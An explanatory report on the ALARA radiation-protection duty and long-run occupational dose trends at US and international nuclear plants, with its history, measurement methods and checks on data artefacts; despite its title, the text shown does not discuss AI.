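# Long-run trends in occupational radiation doses under ALARA programs, and what they suggest for AI developers

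## What is ALARA, and how is a workforce's radiation dose measured?

ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", is a legal duty in radiation protection. Anyone licensed to work with radioactive material must keep people's radiation doses below the legal limit, and as far below it as cost and technology reasonably allow. The duty covers nuclear power plants, hospitals, fuel factories and the radiographers who inspect pipeline welds with radioactive sources. Britain has a similar duty, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which applies to risks of all kinds.

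A reduction duty of this sort, unlike an ordinary safety limit, still applies once the limit has been met. It is hard to test whether such duties work, because few industries have measured one risk in the same way for decades. Nuclear power is one that has. American plants have reported their workers' doses to the government since 1969, which gives anyone considering a similar duty for AI developers an unusually long record to consult. The duty may not last much longer in the United States. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, proposed deleting it and leaving the dose limits unchanged, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

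### Dose, rem and the limit

Ionizing radiation harms the body by depositing energy in tissue. The energy deposited per unit of mass is the absorbed dose, which the United States measures in rad. Some types of radiation do more harm than others at the same absorbed dose, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (1991) multiplies the absorbed dose by a quality factor: 1 for gamma rays, X-rays and beta particles, 10 for neutrons of unknown energy, and 20 for alpha particles. The product is the dose in rem, so 1 rad of alpha radiation is 20 rem. Most of the world uses the sievert instead, which equals 100 rem, so 1 rem is 10 millisieverts (mSv).

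A second weighting accounts for doses that reach only part of the body. Each organ has a factor for its share of the total cancer and hereditary risk, such as 0.12 for the lungs and 0.03 for the thyroid, so a dose of 1 rem to the thyroid alone counts as 0.03 rem to the whole person. US records use the total effective dose equivalent (TEDE), which is the dose from sources outside the body plus the dose from material the worker has breathed in or swallowed. The internal dose includes all the dose the material will deliver over the 50 years after intake.

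The yearly dose limit for an adult worker is 5 rem (50 mSv) of TEDE, with separate limits for single organs, the skin and the lens of the eye. The limit covers a worker's combined dose from all employers, so if a welder has already received 2 rem at one plant this year, the next employer may allow only 3 more.

American nuclear power plants use light-water reactors (LWRs), which are cooled by ordinary water. The water picks up traces of metal, neutrons in the core make the metal radioactive, and it settles in pipes, valves and pumps. Reactor workers get most of their dose from this radioactive material, which engineers call the source term. Few people go near the reactor while it runs, so most of the dose comes during outages, when the operator shuts the reactor down for refuelling or repair and crews open up the equipment. In one type of LWR, the boiling-water reactor (BWR), steam from the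 core drives the turbine directly and carries radioactivity with it. The other type, the pressurized-water reactor (PWR), keeps the core's water in a separate loop. Workers at BWRs receive higher doses than workers at PWRs.

Regulators describe a whole workforce's exposure by its collective dose, the sum of all the individual doses, in person-rem. The collective dose is 10 person-rem (100 person-mSv) if 100 workers each receive 0.1 rem, or if 10 workers each receive 1 rem.

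### Why a limit is not enough

Some radiation injuries occur only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below that dose prevents them. US regulations put cataracts in this class. For cancer, the regulations assume that the probability rises in a straight line with dose, starting from zero, and that severity does not depend on dose. This is called the linear no-threshold (LNT) model.

In symbols, a worker with dose *d* has an added risk of fatal cancer of *k* × *d*, where *k* is a constant. Across the workforce, the expected number of added cancer deaths is *k* × *D*, where *D* is the collective dose. If *k* is 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, about the value regulators commonly use, the 100 workers above face 0.005 expected deaths, a 1-in-200 chance that the year's work kills one of them. The ten workers at 1 rem face the same total. So a plant that sends in more people for shorter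 shifts cuts each person's dose but doesn't reduce the expected harm, and may increase it, because each extra worker also receives a dose walking in and out. This is why plants track collective dose as well as individual dose.

If the linear no-threshold (LNT) model holds, no dose limit above zero is strictly safe, and the limit marks the most risk the regulator will tolerate. According to its 2026 proposal, the NRC chose the present limit in 1991 so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without radiation. A worker at 4 rem is within the legal limit but, under LNT, carries four times the added risk of a worker at 1 rem. A reasonable regulator would therefore want the higher dose reduced wherever this can be done at low cost, as ALARA requires.

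At the doses that matter here, the straight-line relation between dose and cancer risk is an assumption. The NRC acknowledged in 1991 that science had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer at all, and it adopted LNT as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. Direct evidence comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombs. According to the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, their risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray, or 10 rem of gamma radiation. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect, and about 20 percent of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers anyway. Ten rem is twice the US annual limit, and practically every yearly dose in the plant records is too low for cancer counts to show whether the assumption holds.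 This uncertainty contributes to the current dispute over ALARA.

### The wording of the duty

*Radiation protection programs* (1991), in the Code of Federal Regulations at Title 10, section 20.1101, sets out the ALARA requirement in paragraph (b). Licensees "shall use, to the extent practical, procedures and engineering controls" based on sound radiation protection principles to keep doses to workers and the public "as low as is reasonably achievable". The neighbouring paragraphs require licensees to have a documented radiation protection program and review it at least once a year.

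Section 20.1003 defines the term. ALARA means "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures "as far below the dose limits" as is practical, given the purpose of the licensed work. The definition then lists what a licensee may weigh:

- the state of technology;
- the economics of improvements, both in relation to the state of technology and in relation to the benefits to public health and safety;
- other societal and socioeconomic considerations;
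- the use of nuclear energy and licensed materials in the public interest.

So the duty takes cost into account, and the text sets no dose at which a plant may stop making reductions. When the NRC rejected petitions against LNT and ALARA in 2021, it explained that it judges compliance by whether a licensee has taken reasonable measures to track doses and, if necessary, reduce them. Doses need not have reached an absolute minimum, and the licensee need not have tried every possible method.

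The Health Physics Society, the American professional body for radiation protection, traces the idea behind ALARA to a 1954 National Bureau of Standards handbook, which recommended keeping exposure "at the lowest possible level in all cases". By 1957 the wording had softened to "as low as practical". In December 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wrote "as low as practicable" into its rules on reactor effluents. Its definition of the phrase, preserved in an early NRC document, already referred to the state of technology and the economics of improvements. The NRC adopted the present phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", in *Change of Terminology for "ALAP" Limits* (1975), a notice it sent for publication on 19 December of that year. The factors a licensee could weigh stayed much the same, so the change seems to have been mostly one of name.

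A later change in wording may have mattered more. In the 1970s, Part 20, the NRC's radiation protection standards, said that licensees "should" make every reasonable effort to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The 1991 revision changed "should" to "shall", and licensees had until January 1994 to comply. The general rule was therefore worded as a recommendation for roughly the first 25 years of the dose record, which affects how much of any early fall in doses can be attributed to legal requirements.

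The Health Physics Society also points out that ALARA has been applied in two different ways. When the NRC issued design objectives for reactor effluents in 1975, its own staff weighed the costs and benefits and wrote the results into the rule. For workers' doses, the licensee does the weighing, job by job.

Outside the United States, the counterpart of ALARA is called optimisation. It is one of three principles in the ICRP's system, along with justification (no exposure without a benefit that outweighs it) and limitation (no individual above the dose limit). According to an older NRC document, when a reanalysis of the bomb survivors' data pointed to higher cancer risks in 1987, the ICRP saw no immediate need for lower limits, reasoning that limits should not be the primary control where people practise ALARA. Within a few years, however, it cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem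 a year to 2 rem a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 5. The NRC kept its limit at 5 rem a year. American law therefore permits a wider range of doses, and within that range ALARA is the main thing pushing doses down.

### A job under an ALARA program

The regulation does not specify the steps of an ALARA program. The U.S. Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites and rules, issued a manual meant to give those sites the basis for a "formally structured and auditable" program. Staff taking the National Nuclear Security Administration's training module *U.S. Department of Energy Orders* (2013) are expected to know what should trigger a formal ALARA review. Commercial plants have settled on a similar routine, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers.

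Suppose four fitters must repair a valve in a room where the radiation field is 0.02 rem an hour, and each will need five hours. The radiation protection staff first estimate the collective dose, which is 4 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.4 person-rem, and then look for ways to lower it. Lead blankets would halve the field, but two workers would each spend an hour in the full field hanging and removing them, adding 0.04 person-rem. The total with blankets would be 0.24 person-rem, which is 0.16 lower. If the plant values an avoided person-rem at $10,000, the blankets are worth up to $1,600. A plant that uses a lower value may reasonably decide not to use them. The NRC reports that licensees vary widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and that the amount is generally well above the value the agency publishes.

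The 0.24 person-rem estimate becomes the job's dose goal and counts toward a goal for the whole outage. An ALARA committee reviews jobs with large estimates and can send the plan back or ask for a different method. Its members are usually managers from operations, maintenance and engineering, along with radiation protection staff. Workers then enter under a radiation work permit, which lists the expected radiation field, the protective clothing, the measurements to take and the dose at which a person must leave. Afterwards, the staff compare the actual dose with the plan. If a seized bolt pushed the job to 0.3 person-rem, they record the reason so the next crew to open that valve can plan for it.

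### From the badge to the national record

Workers wear a dosimeter, a small device that measures their external radiation dose. A common type, the thermoluminescent dosimeter, contains a crystal that stores energy from radiation and releases it as light when a laboratory heats it. Many plants add an electronic dosimeter that shows the dose as it builds up and sounds an alarm at a preset level. To estimate the dose from radioactive material inside the body, technicians measure the radiation coming out of the worker, test samples, or multiply the concentration in the air by the hours the worker spent in it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the external dose to be recorded for the part of the body that received the most, unless the licensee uses another method that the NRC has approved. The recorded dose therefore tends to overstate the whole-body dose when the radiation field was uneven.

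A plant must monitor any adult who is likely to receive more than 10 percent of a dose limit from external sources (0.5 rem for the whole body), and everyone who enters a high-radiation area. Many plants also report everyone who wore a badge, including visitors and office staff, so the records contain many zeros. Of the 122,389 people monitored at power reactors in 2024, 70,307 had no measurable dose, according to the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*. "Measurable" means any reported dose above zero. Averages depend heavily on whether they include the zeros. The 2024 average was 0.04 rem per monitored person, but 0.09 rem per person with a measurable dose.

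By 30 April each year, the plants send the previous year's doses to the Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS), a database at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Atomic Energy Commission ordered the first such reports in November 1968. The NRC publishes the results each year in its *Annual Report on Occupational Radiation Exposure, NUREG-0713*, and editions from 1976 on are available for download. The record is complete for power reactors because the NRC licenses all of them. Many hospitals and radiography firms answer to state regulators instead and need not report to the NRC.

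Dose totals from before and after 1994 are not strictly comparable because the form of the reports changed that year. Before then, plants reported only the number of people in each dose range, and analysts in some cases estimated the total by multiplying that number by the midpoint of the range. Fifty people between 0.10 and 0.25 rem would count as 50 × 0.175, or 8.75 person-rem. But people tend to cluster in the lower part of a range, and if these fifty averaged 0.15 rem, the true total was 7.5 person-rem. The NRC puts the resulting overstatement at about 10 percent. The earlier figures also leave out internal dose, which is small at most facilities. A drop of a few percent between 1993 and 1994 may therefore reflect the change in reporting, but a drop by half could not.

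In every year, dosimeters also miss very small exposures, which are recorded as zeros. This probably makes little difference to the total. If each of the 70,307 people without a measurable dose in 2024 had received 0.005 rem, the reactors' collective dose of 4,903 person-rem would have been about 7 percent higher.

Travelling workers cause a larger distortion. Specialist crews move from one outage to the next, and each plant reports only the dose it gave them, so one person can appear several times. In 2024, two or more licensees monitored 22,509 people. The NRC corrects for this across all the kinds of facility it covers:

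| 2024, all reporting licensees | As the licensees reported | Each person counted once |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 133,240 | 90,579 |
| People with a measurable dose | 59,338 | 42,352 |
| Collective dose (person-rem) | 6,816 | 6,816 |
| Average measurable dose (rem) | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The correction leaves the collective dose unchanged, because that sum counts every rem once, but it raises the average by almost half. An uncorrected average makes the typical worker look safer than they are, especially in industries that rely on travelling crews.

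The NRC does not require licensees to report the uncertainty of their dose measurements, so the accuracy of the readings is unknown at the national level. The significance tests in the NRC's yearly volumes, which compare the latest figure with the average of the previous five years, therefore do not account for errors in the badge readings.

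## How did doses at US nuclear plants change between 1969 and 2016?

Collective dose at US nuclear plants rose steeply through the 1970s, peaked in the early 1980s and then fell for three decades. The record begins in 1969, when workers received 1,250 person-rem. They received nearly 54,000 in 1980 and 5,366 in 2016. At 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, the rate used above to illustrate the LNT model, the 1980 doses would eventually cause about 27 deaths and the 2016 doses fewer than 3.

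### The rise

The figures for 1969 and 1980 come from *Dose reduction at nuclear power plants*, a 1983 conference paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre. Between those years, the plants' yearly output of electricity grew about 23-fold, from 1,289 to 29,155 megawatt-years. (A megawatt-year is the energy a 1-megawatt plant produces by running for a year without a break.) The workers' combined dose grew about 43-fold, so the dose per megawatt-year rose from 0.97 to 1.85 person-rem. The paper attributes the rise in combined dose mainly to the growth in output and secondly to the increasing age of the plants. Older plants have had more time to collect radioactive metal in their pipes, and more of their parts need repair.

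*The Program of the ALARA Center at Brookhaven National Laboratory* (Khan and Baum, 1993) reports that dose rose gradually from 1969 to 1973, at roughly the same rate as electricity output. After 1978, output stayed nearly flat for several years while dose climbed steeply. The paper attributes part of the climb to changes that the NRC ordered at many plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted. Crews had to make these changes inside plants that were already radioactive, so the work added dose without adding electricity.

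A single job could expose workers to a large collective dose in this period. Brookhaven staff visited 18 reactor sites to collect data on the jobs with the highest doses. At BWRs, workers received an average of 290 person-rem from inspecting and repairing snubbers, the shock absorbers that hold pipes steady in an earthquake. At the worst plant, they received 1,400. By 1991, workers at the average American reactor received less than 290 person-rem in a whole year.

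### The fall

Because the number of reactors kept changing, the average dose per reactor shows the decline better than the total does. The average was 753 person-rem in 1983. It fell to 708 in 1984, when the NRC says the decline began, and to 333 by 1990.

The NRC first announced an average dose of 253 person-rem per reactor for 1991. *Errata for 1991 LWR Occupational Dose Data Report* (Hinson, 1992) corrected the dose for the Cooper plant in Nebraska from 14 person-rem to 405. The error had put Cooper at the top of the ranking of low-dose BWRs. The correction raised the BWR average from 314 to 324 person-rem and the average for all reactors to 257, an increase of less than 2 percent.

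| Year | Reactors | Collective dose (person-rem) | Dose per reactor (person-rem) | Average measurable dose (rem) | Dose per megawatt-year (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | – | 1,250 | – | – | 0.97 |
| 1980 | – | nearly 54,000 | – | – | 1.85 |
| 1983 | – | – | 753 | 0.66 | – |
| 1990 | 110 | 36,592 | 333 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1991 | 111 | 28,521 | 257 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1994 | 107 | 21,672 | 203 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
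| 2004 | 104 | 10,368 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2010 | 104 | 8,631 | 83 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2016 | 99 | 5,366 | 54 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The rows for 1990 and 1991 come from Hinson. Those from 1994 on come from the NRC's volume for 2024, in which the agency recalculated the whole series back to 1994.

The decline slowed over time. Dose per reactor fell by 73 percent in the 11 years from 1983 to 1994, then took 22 years, until 2016, to fall by 73 percent again. The faster decline came before January 1994, while the general ALARA rule still used the word "should". This timing affects how much of the decline can be credited to the duty.

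The US had 57 operating reactors in 1977 and 111 in 1991, but Hinson notes that their combined dose was lower in 1991. The average dose per reactor that year was the lowest in 22 years. The total kept falling, and in 2016 workers at all 99 reactors together received about four and a half times the 1,185 person-rem that workers at a single BWR, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, received in 1991.

Dose per unit of electricity fell by 80 percent between 1994 and 2016, somewhat faster than dose per reactor. The average reactor produced 697 megawatt-years in 1994 and 924 in 2016, about a third more, because plants ran for more of the year and had slightly larger capacity on average. When a reactor is shut down for fewer days, it produces more electricity and its workers spend fewer days inside the equipment, so dose per unit of electricity partly counts the same improvement twice. It is useful for judging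 how much radiation workers receive for the electricity produced, but dose per reactor is a better measure of how well a plant protects its workers.

Annual doses at individual plants vary far more than the national average. Duane Arnold, a BWR in Iowa, recorded 194 person-rem in 1989, 861 in 1990 and 202 in 1991. Outages explain most of these swings. The NRC found that outages accounted for more than 87 percent of the dose at the 11 units with the highest doses in 1991. Plants stagger their outages, which smooths the national average, though not completely. In 2010 the average fell 14 percent, which the NRC attributed to an 11 percent drop in outage hours.

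For the same reason, ending the comparison in 2016 slightly overstates the decline. Dose per reactor was 71 person-rem in 2015, 54 in 2016 and 65 in 2017. The three-year average fell from 191 person-rem in 1994–1996 to 65 in 2014–2016, a drop of 66 percent, compared with 73 percent when using single years.

### Boiling-water and pressurized-water reactors

Worker doses fell at both boiling water reactors (BWRs) and pressurized water reactors (PWRs), but they stayed higher at BWRs. The dose at the average BWR was 2.4 times that at the average PWR in 1994 and 3.1 times in 2016.

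| | BWR 1994 | BWR 2016 | PWR 1994 | PWR 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 37 | 34 | 70 | 65 |
| Dose per reactor (person-rem) | 327 | 98 | 137 | 31 |
| Workers with measurable dose, per reactor | 1,059 | 921 | 633 | 432 |
| Average measurable dose (rem) | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Dose per megawatt-year (person-rem) | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Between 1994 and 2016, the average annual collective dose per reactor fell 77 percent at PWRs and 70 percent at BWRs. The absolute drop was larger at BWRs, 229 person-rem against 106, because they started from a higher dose. The average BWR in 2016 had a lower collective dose than the average PWR in 1994.

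### Fewer workers, or smaller doses for each?

The record shows whether plants cut individual doses simply by sending in more people, since dose per reactor is the product of two numbers that the NRC publishes:

dose per reactor = workers with a measurable dose per reactor × average measurable dose

In 1994, an average of 780 exposed workers per reactor received about 0.26 rem each, for a collective dose of 203 person-rem per reactor. In 2016, 600 workers per reactor received about 0.09 rem each, for a collective dose of 54 person-rem. The number of exposed workers fell along with the average dose, so plants did not lower individual doses merely by spreading the same total over more people.

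Measured in logarithms, lower individual doses account for 80 percent of the fall in dose per reactor, and the smaller number of workers accounts for the other 20 percent. Logarithms are needed because the two factors multiply, so a split in person-rem depends on which change is counted first. If the average dose had fallen while the number of workers stayed at 780, dose per reactor would have dropped by 132 person-rem, or 89 percent of the actual fall. If the number of workers had already fallen to 600, the same cut in the average dose would have removed only about 101 person-rem, or 68 percent. Logarithms remove this ambiguity by turning the product into a sum. Dose per reactor fell by a factor of 3.74, the number of workers by a factor of 1.30, and the average dose by a factor of 2.87. The natural logarithms are 1.32, 0.26 and 1.06, and 1.06 is 80 percent of 1.32. The share due to lower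 individual doses is 88 percent at BWRs and 74 percent at PWRs.

A rougher version of the same calculation covers the earlier period. In 1983, the average dose was 753 person-rem per reactor and 0.66 rem per worker, which implies about 1,140 workers with a measurable dose at each reactor. In 1991 there were about 880. Lower individual doses account for roughly three quarters of the fall in collective dose per reactor between those years, so the pattern was already in place before the NRC changed its reporting rules.

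The 80 percent figure is biased because the numbers above count travelling workers once for every plant. The NRC also publishes the distribution with each person counted once. On that basis, the average measurable dose fell 60 percent, from 0.304 rem in 1994 to 0.122 rem in 2016, compared with 65 percent in the uncorrected figures. The correction is larger in 2016 because workers had become more mobile, with 1.35 dose records per exposed person, up from 1.17 in 1994. With each person counted once, lower individual doses account for about 70 percent of the fall in collective dose per reactor, and a smaller workforce accounts for about 30 percent. Averaging three years at each end, to allow for the low 2016 figure, puts the share from lower individual doses at 74 percent, or 86 percent with the uncorrected figures. Lower individual doses account for most of the fall in every version of the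 calculation, though their exact share is uncertain.

The average also doesn't show the fall in the highest doses, which carry the greatest individual risk. With each person counted once, the number of reactor workers who received 1 rem or more fell from 4,770 in 1994 to 349 in 2016. The number who received 2 rem or more, the maximum yearly average that the ICRP recommends, fell from 548 to 17. No licensee gave anyone as much as 2 rem in 2016, so those 17 people must have reached that level through combined doses from more than one licensee.

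The number of records between zero and 0.1 rem rose from 36,528 to 43,386, while the number at 0.1 rem or more fell from 46,725 to 15,967. Many of the people in the lowest group would presumably have been in a higher group twenty years earlier.

The very highest doses had mostly disappeared earlier. Across all the kinds of facility that report to it, the NRC counted 4,734 people with doses above 2 rem in 1985 and 366 in 2004. It counted 15 people above 5 rem in 1985 and none in 2004. These totals include radiographers as well as reactor workers, so they are only a rough guide to doses at the plants.

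### Could the record be misleading?

Several changes in how the NRC collects and counts the data might explain part of the fall. The effects of most of these changes can be estimated.

The most obvious possible explanation is the switch in 1994 from midpoint estimates to individual doses. The 1994 data can be used to test this because they include both the exact total and the number of people in each dose range. The old midpoint method gives about 23,290 person-rem, which is about 8 percent higher than the true total of 21,534 for the same records and close to the 10 percent overestimate that the NRC warns of.

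Only some plants were affected. For 1991, for instance, Browns Ferry and Dresden sent in actual totals, while staff calculated those for Clinton and FitzPatrick. If the midpoint method overstated the calculated doses by the same 8 percent that year, the published total was about 4 percent too high, and the true total was about 27,400 person-rem. Even if the 1983 average was overstated by the full 10 percent, the fall to 2016 would be 92 percent, compared with 93 percent in the published figures.

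Including internal dose from 1994 onward has the opposite effect, raising the later figures, but the increase is tiny at reactors. In 2024, internal dose was 0.26 of 4,903 person-rem.

The series for dose per megawatt-year also has a break in 1997, when the NRC switched from each reactor's gross output to its net output, which excludes the electricity the plant itself consumes. Dividing by a smaller number raises the later figures, so the real improvement was slightly greater than the published series shows. Total output fell by 10 percent between 1996 and 1997. If the new definition caused the whole drop, the comparable 1994 figure would be 0.32 person-rem per megawatt-year instead of the 0.29 in the table. The true effect must be smaller, because output rose by 7 percent the next year, with four fewer reactors and no further change in the definition.

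New plants were also still opening in the 1980s, and their pipes had not yet built up radioactive deposits. Workers at Comanche Peak, a PWR in Texas, received a collective dose of 148 person-rem in 1991, its first full year of operation, compared with 223 at the average PWR. Such plants lowered the average dose per reactor without any improvement at older plants. But they cannot explain why the total dose almost halved between 1980 and 1991, because a new plant can only add to the total.

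After 1994 the risk is the reverse, that the average fell because the worst plants closed. The NRC's yearly averages include only reactors in commercial operation at the end of the year, so they leave out any that have shut for good. In 2013, for example, the NRC dropped four PWRs: Crystal River, Kewaunee and two units at San Onofre. As a deliberately harsh assumption, if twelve of the 107 reactors of 1994 had closed by 2016, and each had given its workers twice the average dose, the other 95 would have averaged 177 person-rem in 1994. The fall to 54 would then be 69 percent, compared with 73 percent in the published figures. Closures could therefore account for at most a few percentage points of the decline, unless the closed plants were much worse than that.

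Revisions to the old figures have also been small. The NRC's memo on 1995 doses gave an average of 199 person-rem per reactor for 109 reactors, while the current series gives 198 for 107 reactors. For 2004 and 2010, the original reports and the current series agree exactly.

BWRs made up 34.6 percent of the reactors in 1994 and 34.3 percent in 2016, and dose fell by at least 70 percent at both BWRs and PWRs. The drop in the average therefore did not come from a shift from BWRs to PWRs, which would have lowered it even if doses within each type had stayed the same.

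The series covers only operating reactors, so it omits the workers who dismantle closed plants, and this omission cannot be tested in the same way. The 1991 averages, for example, exclude the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island and six other closed units. The averages therefore leave out part of the dose from the industry's first decades, and they will leave out more of it as further plants are dismantled.

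## How do plants share dose information, and did doses fall in other countries?

The American figures cover plants under only one regulator, so they cannot show whether doses fell under other rules. Most countries with nuclear power pool data on their workers' doses in the Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE), a database and exchange network that opened on 1 January 1992 after a two-year pilot. ISOE is also meant to help plants learn from one another how to lower doses, so it may have contributed to the fall as well as recorded it.

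### Who runs ISOE and what members exchange

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, founded ISOE through its Nuclear Energy Agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became a co-sponsor in 1993 so that plants in countries outside the OECD agency could join. A management board of plant operators and regulators makes ISOE's main decisions, and four technical centres in Tokyo, near Paris, at the University of Illinois and at the IAEA do the daily work.

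Membership is voluntary. At the end of 2022, 77 licensees and 27 regulatory authorities in 31 countries belonged, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), the annual report for 2022. The database covered 369 operating reactors, more than 91 percent of the world's total, and 134 closed ones. Eighteen of the operating reactors were not members, but national regulators can submit official figures for them.

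The database has four parts, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ISOE studies show local effect on dose management*:

- each operating plant's collective dose, split into normal operation, planned and unplanned outages, and particular jobs and types of worker;
- features of the plant that affect dose, such as its materials, water chemistry and shutdown procedures;
- experience with particular jobs, including which methods cut the dose;
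- doses at closed plants.

Operators can see all of the ISOE data, while regulators get a reduced version that includes the plants in their own country. The ISOE website also has a question forum with an operators-only section, where a company can ask others for advice without its regulator reading the exchange.

Members also write yearly country reports, some of which describe mistakes openly. The 2023 reports (ISOE, 2024) include a long list of incidents at Belgium's two plants. At Doel, several workers were contaminated, one of them on the face, because a crew had reused equipment from another reactor without cleaning it first. At Tihange, managers found that someone had given a worker the answers to the site access test.

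In return, members can compare themselves with similar plants. Bruce Power, a Canadian operator, reported in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that its average over the previous 18 months was 77 person-rem per reactor, compared with an industry target of 65. Members also visit each other's plants, ask the technical centres urgent questions, and meet at yearly symposia.

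Plants can share advice about specific jobs. In January 2003, the North American centre held a workshop on replacing the lid of a pressurized-water reactor, a job that several American plants were facing. The French utility EDF had done the first such replacement at its Bugey plant in 1993, and it sent a plant manager to describe its experience, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2004). At the symposium two years later, participants discussed lid replacements at three American plants. The published accounts of these meetings do not include the doses, so it is unclear whether the French advice reduced them.

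### The international record

ISOE reports doses in person-sieverts, each equal to 100 person-rem. It lists separately two reactor types that the American fleet lacks. The VVER is a Soviet-designed pressurized-water reactor common in Russia and eastern Europe. The CANDU, a Canadian design that uses heavy water, makes up nearly all of the class ISOE calls pressurized heavy-water reactors.

The table shows the average yearly dose per operating reactor in person-rem. Figures for the middle period come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), and the others from the 2006 and 2025 volumes. Three-year averages smooth out the outage cycle.

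| Reactor type | 2002–2004 | 2008–2010 | 2020–2022 | 2022 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWR and VVER together | 85 | 68 | 39 | 39 |
| PWR | – | 72 | 40 | 41 |
| VVER | – | 53 | 37 | 33 |
| BWR | 164 | 133 | 74 | 65 |
| CANDU and similar | 114 | 147 | 130 | 129 |

The 2006 volume counts VVERs as PWRs, so the first row combines the two types in every period, weighted by the number of reactors. The table starts in 2002 because the older volumes show the 1990s only as curves, without values. American averages in 1991 were 223 person-rem at PWRs and 324 at BWRs, which gives a rough idea of the earlier level.

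Between 2002–2004 and 2020–2022, the average dose fell by 54 percent at PWRs and VVERs and by 55 percent at BWRs, but rose by 14 percent at CANDU reactors.

The foreword to the report for 2022 states that exposure "has steadily decreased around the world since the early 1990s". Nearly the same sentence has appeared since at least the report for 2002, and it also opens the country reports for 2024. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's own tables show a decrease for most reactors, but not a steady one. The average for all reactor types was 47 person-rem in 2020, 51 in 2021 and 49 in 2022. France, which has about a quarter of the PWRs in the database, averaged 66 person-rem per reactor in 2008–2010 and 68 in 2020–2022. The body of the report is more qualified than the foreword. It describes a downward trend "in most reactors" and notes that doses at heavy-water reactors have risen slowly since their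 low point in 1996–1998.

Trends in single countries look even less steady. ISOE (2025) published 12 national reports for 2024, and Hungary's gives yearly doses since 1983 for the four VVERs at its Paks plant. The total was 403 person-rem in 1991, 162 in 1994, 373 in 2003, 339 in 2011, 92 in 2019 and 133 in 2024. The three-year average fell by only a quarter in the two decades after ISOE opened, from 357 person-rem in 1990–1992 to 268 in 2011–2013. It then more than halved in about a decade, to 125 in 2022–2024.

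The combined dose at Bulgaria's two operating reactors fell quickly from 78 person-rem in 2015 to 34 in 2019, then leveled off, and was 34 again in 2024. In Britain the trend has reversed. The three-year average at Sizewell B, the country's only PWR, was 22 person-rem in 2002–2004 and has climbed in recent years to about 35. The British contributors attribute the increase to more outage work, both planned and unplanned.

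### What distorts the comparison

Japan has the largest effect on the international averages. After the March 2011 tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the country took its reactors out of service, and many never restarted. ISOE still listed 33 Japanese reactors as operating in 2022, including 17 BWRs that generated no power that year. Reactors left idle for years need little of the work that exposes people to radiation, so the average dose at Japanese BWRs fell from 123 person-rem in 2010 to 5 in 2022.

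Excluding Japan from the published figures gives a rough correction. In 2022 the database had 58 operating BWRs averaging 65 person-rem, or about 3,770 in total. Japan's 17 reactors contributed 85 person-rem of that total, so the other 41 averaged about 90 each. The same calculation for 2010 gives an average of 131 outside Japan. Average BWR doses outside Japan therefore fell by about 31 percent between 2010 and 2022, compared with 50 percent in the published averages. For PWRs, excluding Japan reduces the decline from 38 percent to about 22 percent.

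Doses at Japan's PWRs were also rising before the accident, from 100 person-rem per reactor in 2002 to 151 in 2010. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency linked the rise to preventive maintenance, including work on the nozzles of the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure. The shutdowns took Japan's doses from among the highest in PWR countries to among the lowest, but there is no evidence that protection improved. The 2010 average for BWRs also leaves out the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, where the operator was still working out the doses.

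Whether doses fell in Canada depends on whether the average includes refurbishment. After some decades, a CANDU reactor needs new pressure tubes, which hold its fuel, and replacing the hundreds of them shuts it down for three years or more. Canada's report for 2024 counts this work separately. Operating reactors averaged 78 person-rem each, while refurbishment of the equivalent of three reactors added 2,234 person-rem, almost twice the total for all the others. Including refurbishment would raise the national average to about 185 person-rem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the high CANDU averages mainly to this work, so the rising line in its chart mostly reflects the reactors' age and is weak evidence of how well Canadian plants protect workers on ordinary jobs.

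The timing of outages affects annual doses more in countries with few reactors. Sizewell B recorded 4 person-rem in 2020, 37 in 2021 and 3 in 2022, because it does not refuel every year. In 2023, Tihange 1 in Belgium had no outage and recorded 2 person-rem, while Tihange 3 at the same plant had one and recorded 37. Three-year averages smooth out most of this variation, but not the dose from a job done once in a reactor's life. South Africa's Koeberg plant replaced the steam generators of its second reactor in 2024, and workers at that reactor received 201 person-rem, compared with 15 at the first.

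Sometimes data are missing or do not match. Ukraine's reported average of 51 person-rem for 2024 covers only nine of its 15 reactors. The other six are at Zaporizhzhia, which is under Russian occupation, and the Ukrainian company received no dose data from the plant.

For Hungary, the ISOE table gives 18 person-rem per reactor in 2022, while the badge readings in the national series work out to about 30. The type of dosimeter explains little of this gap, since electronic and badge readings at Paks differed by only 8 percent in 2024. The ISOE figure may leave out workers who did not need a special dosimetry permit. These workers received about a quarter of the dose in 2024.

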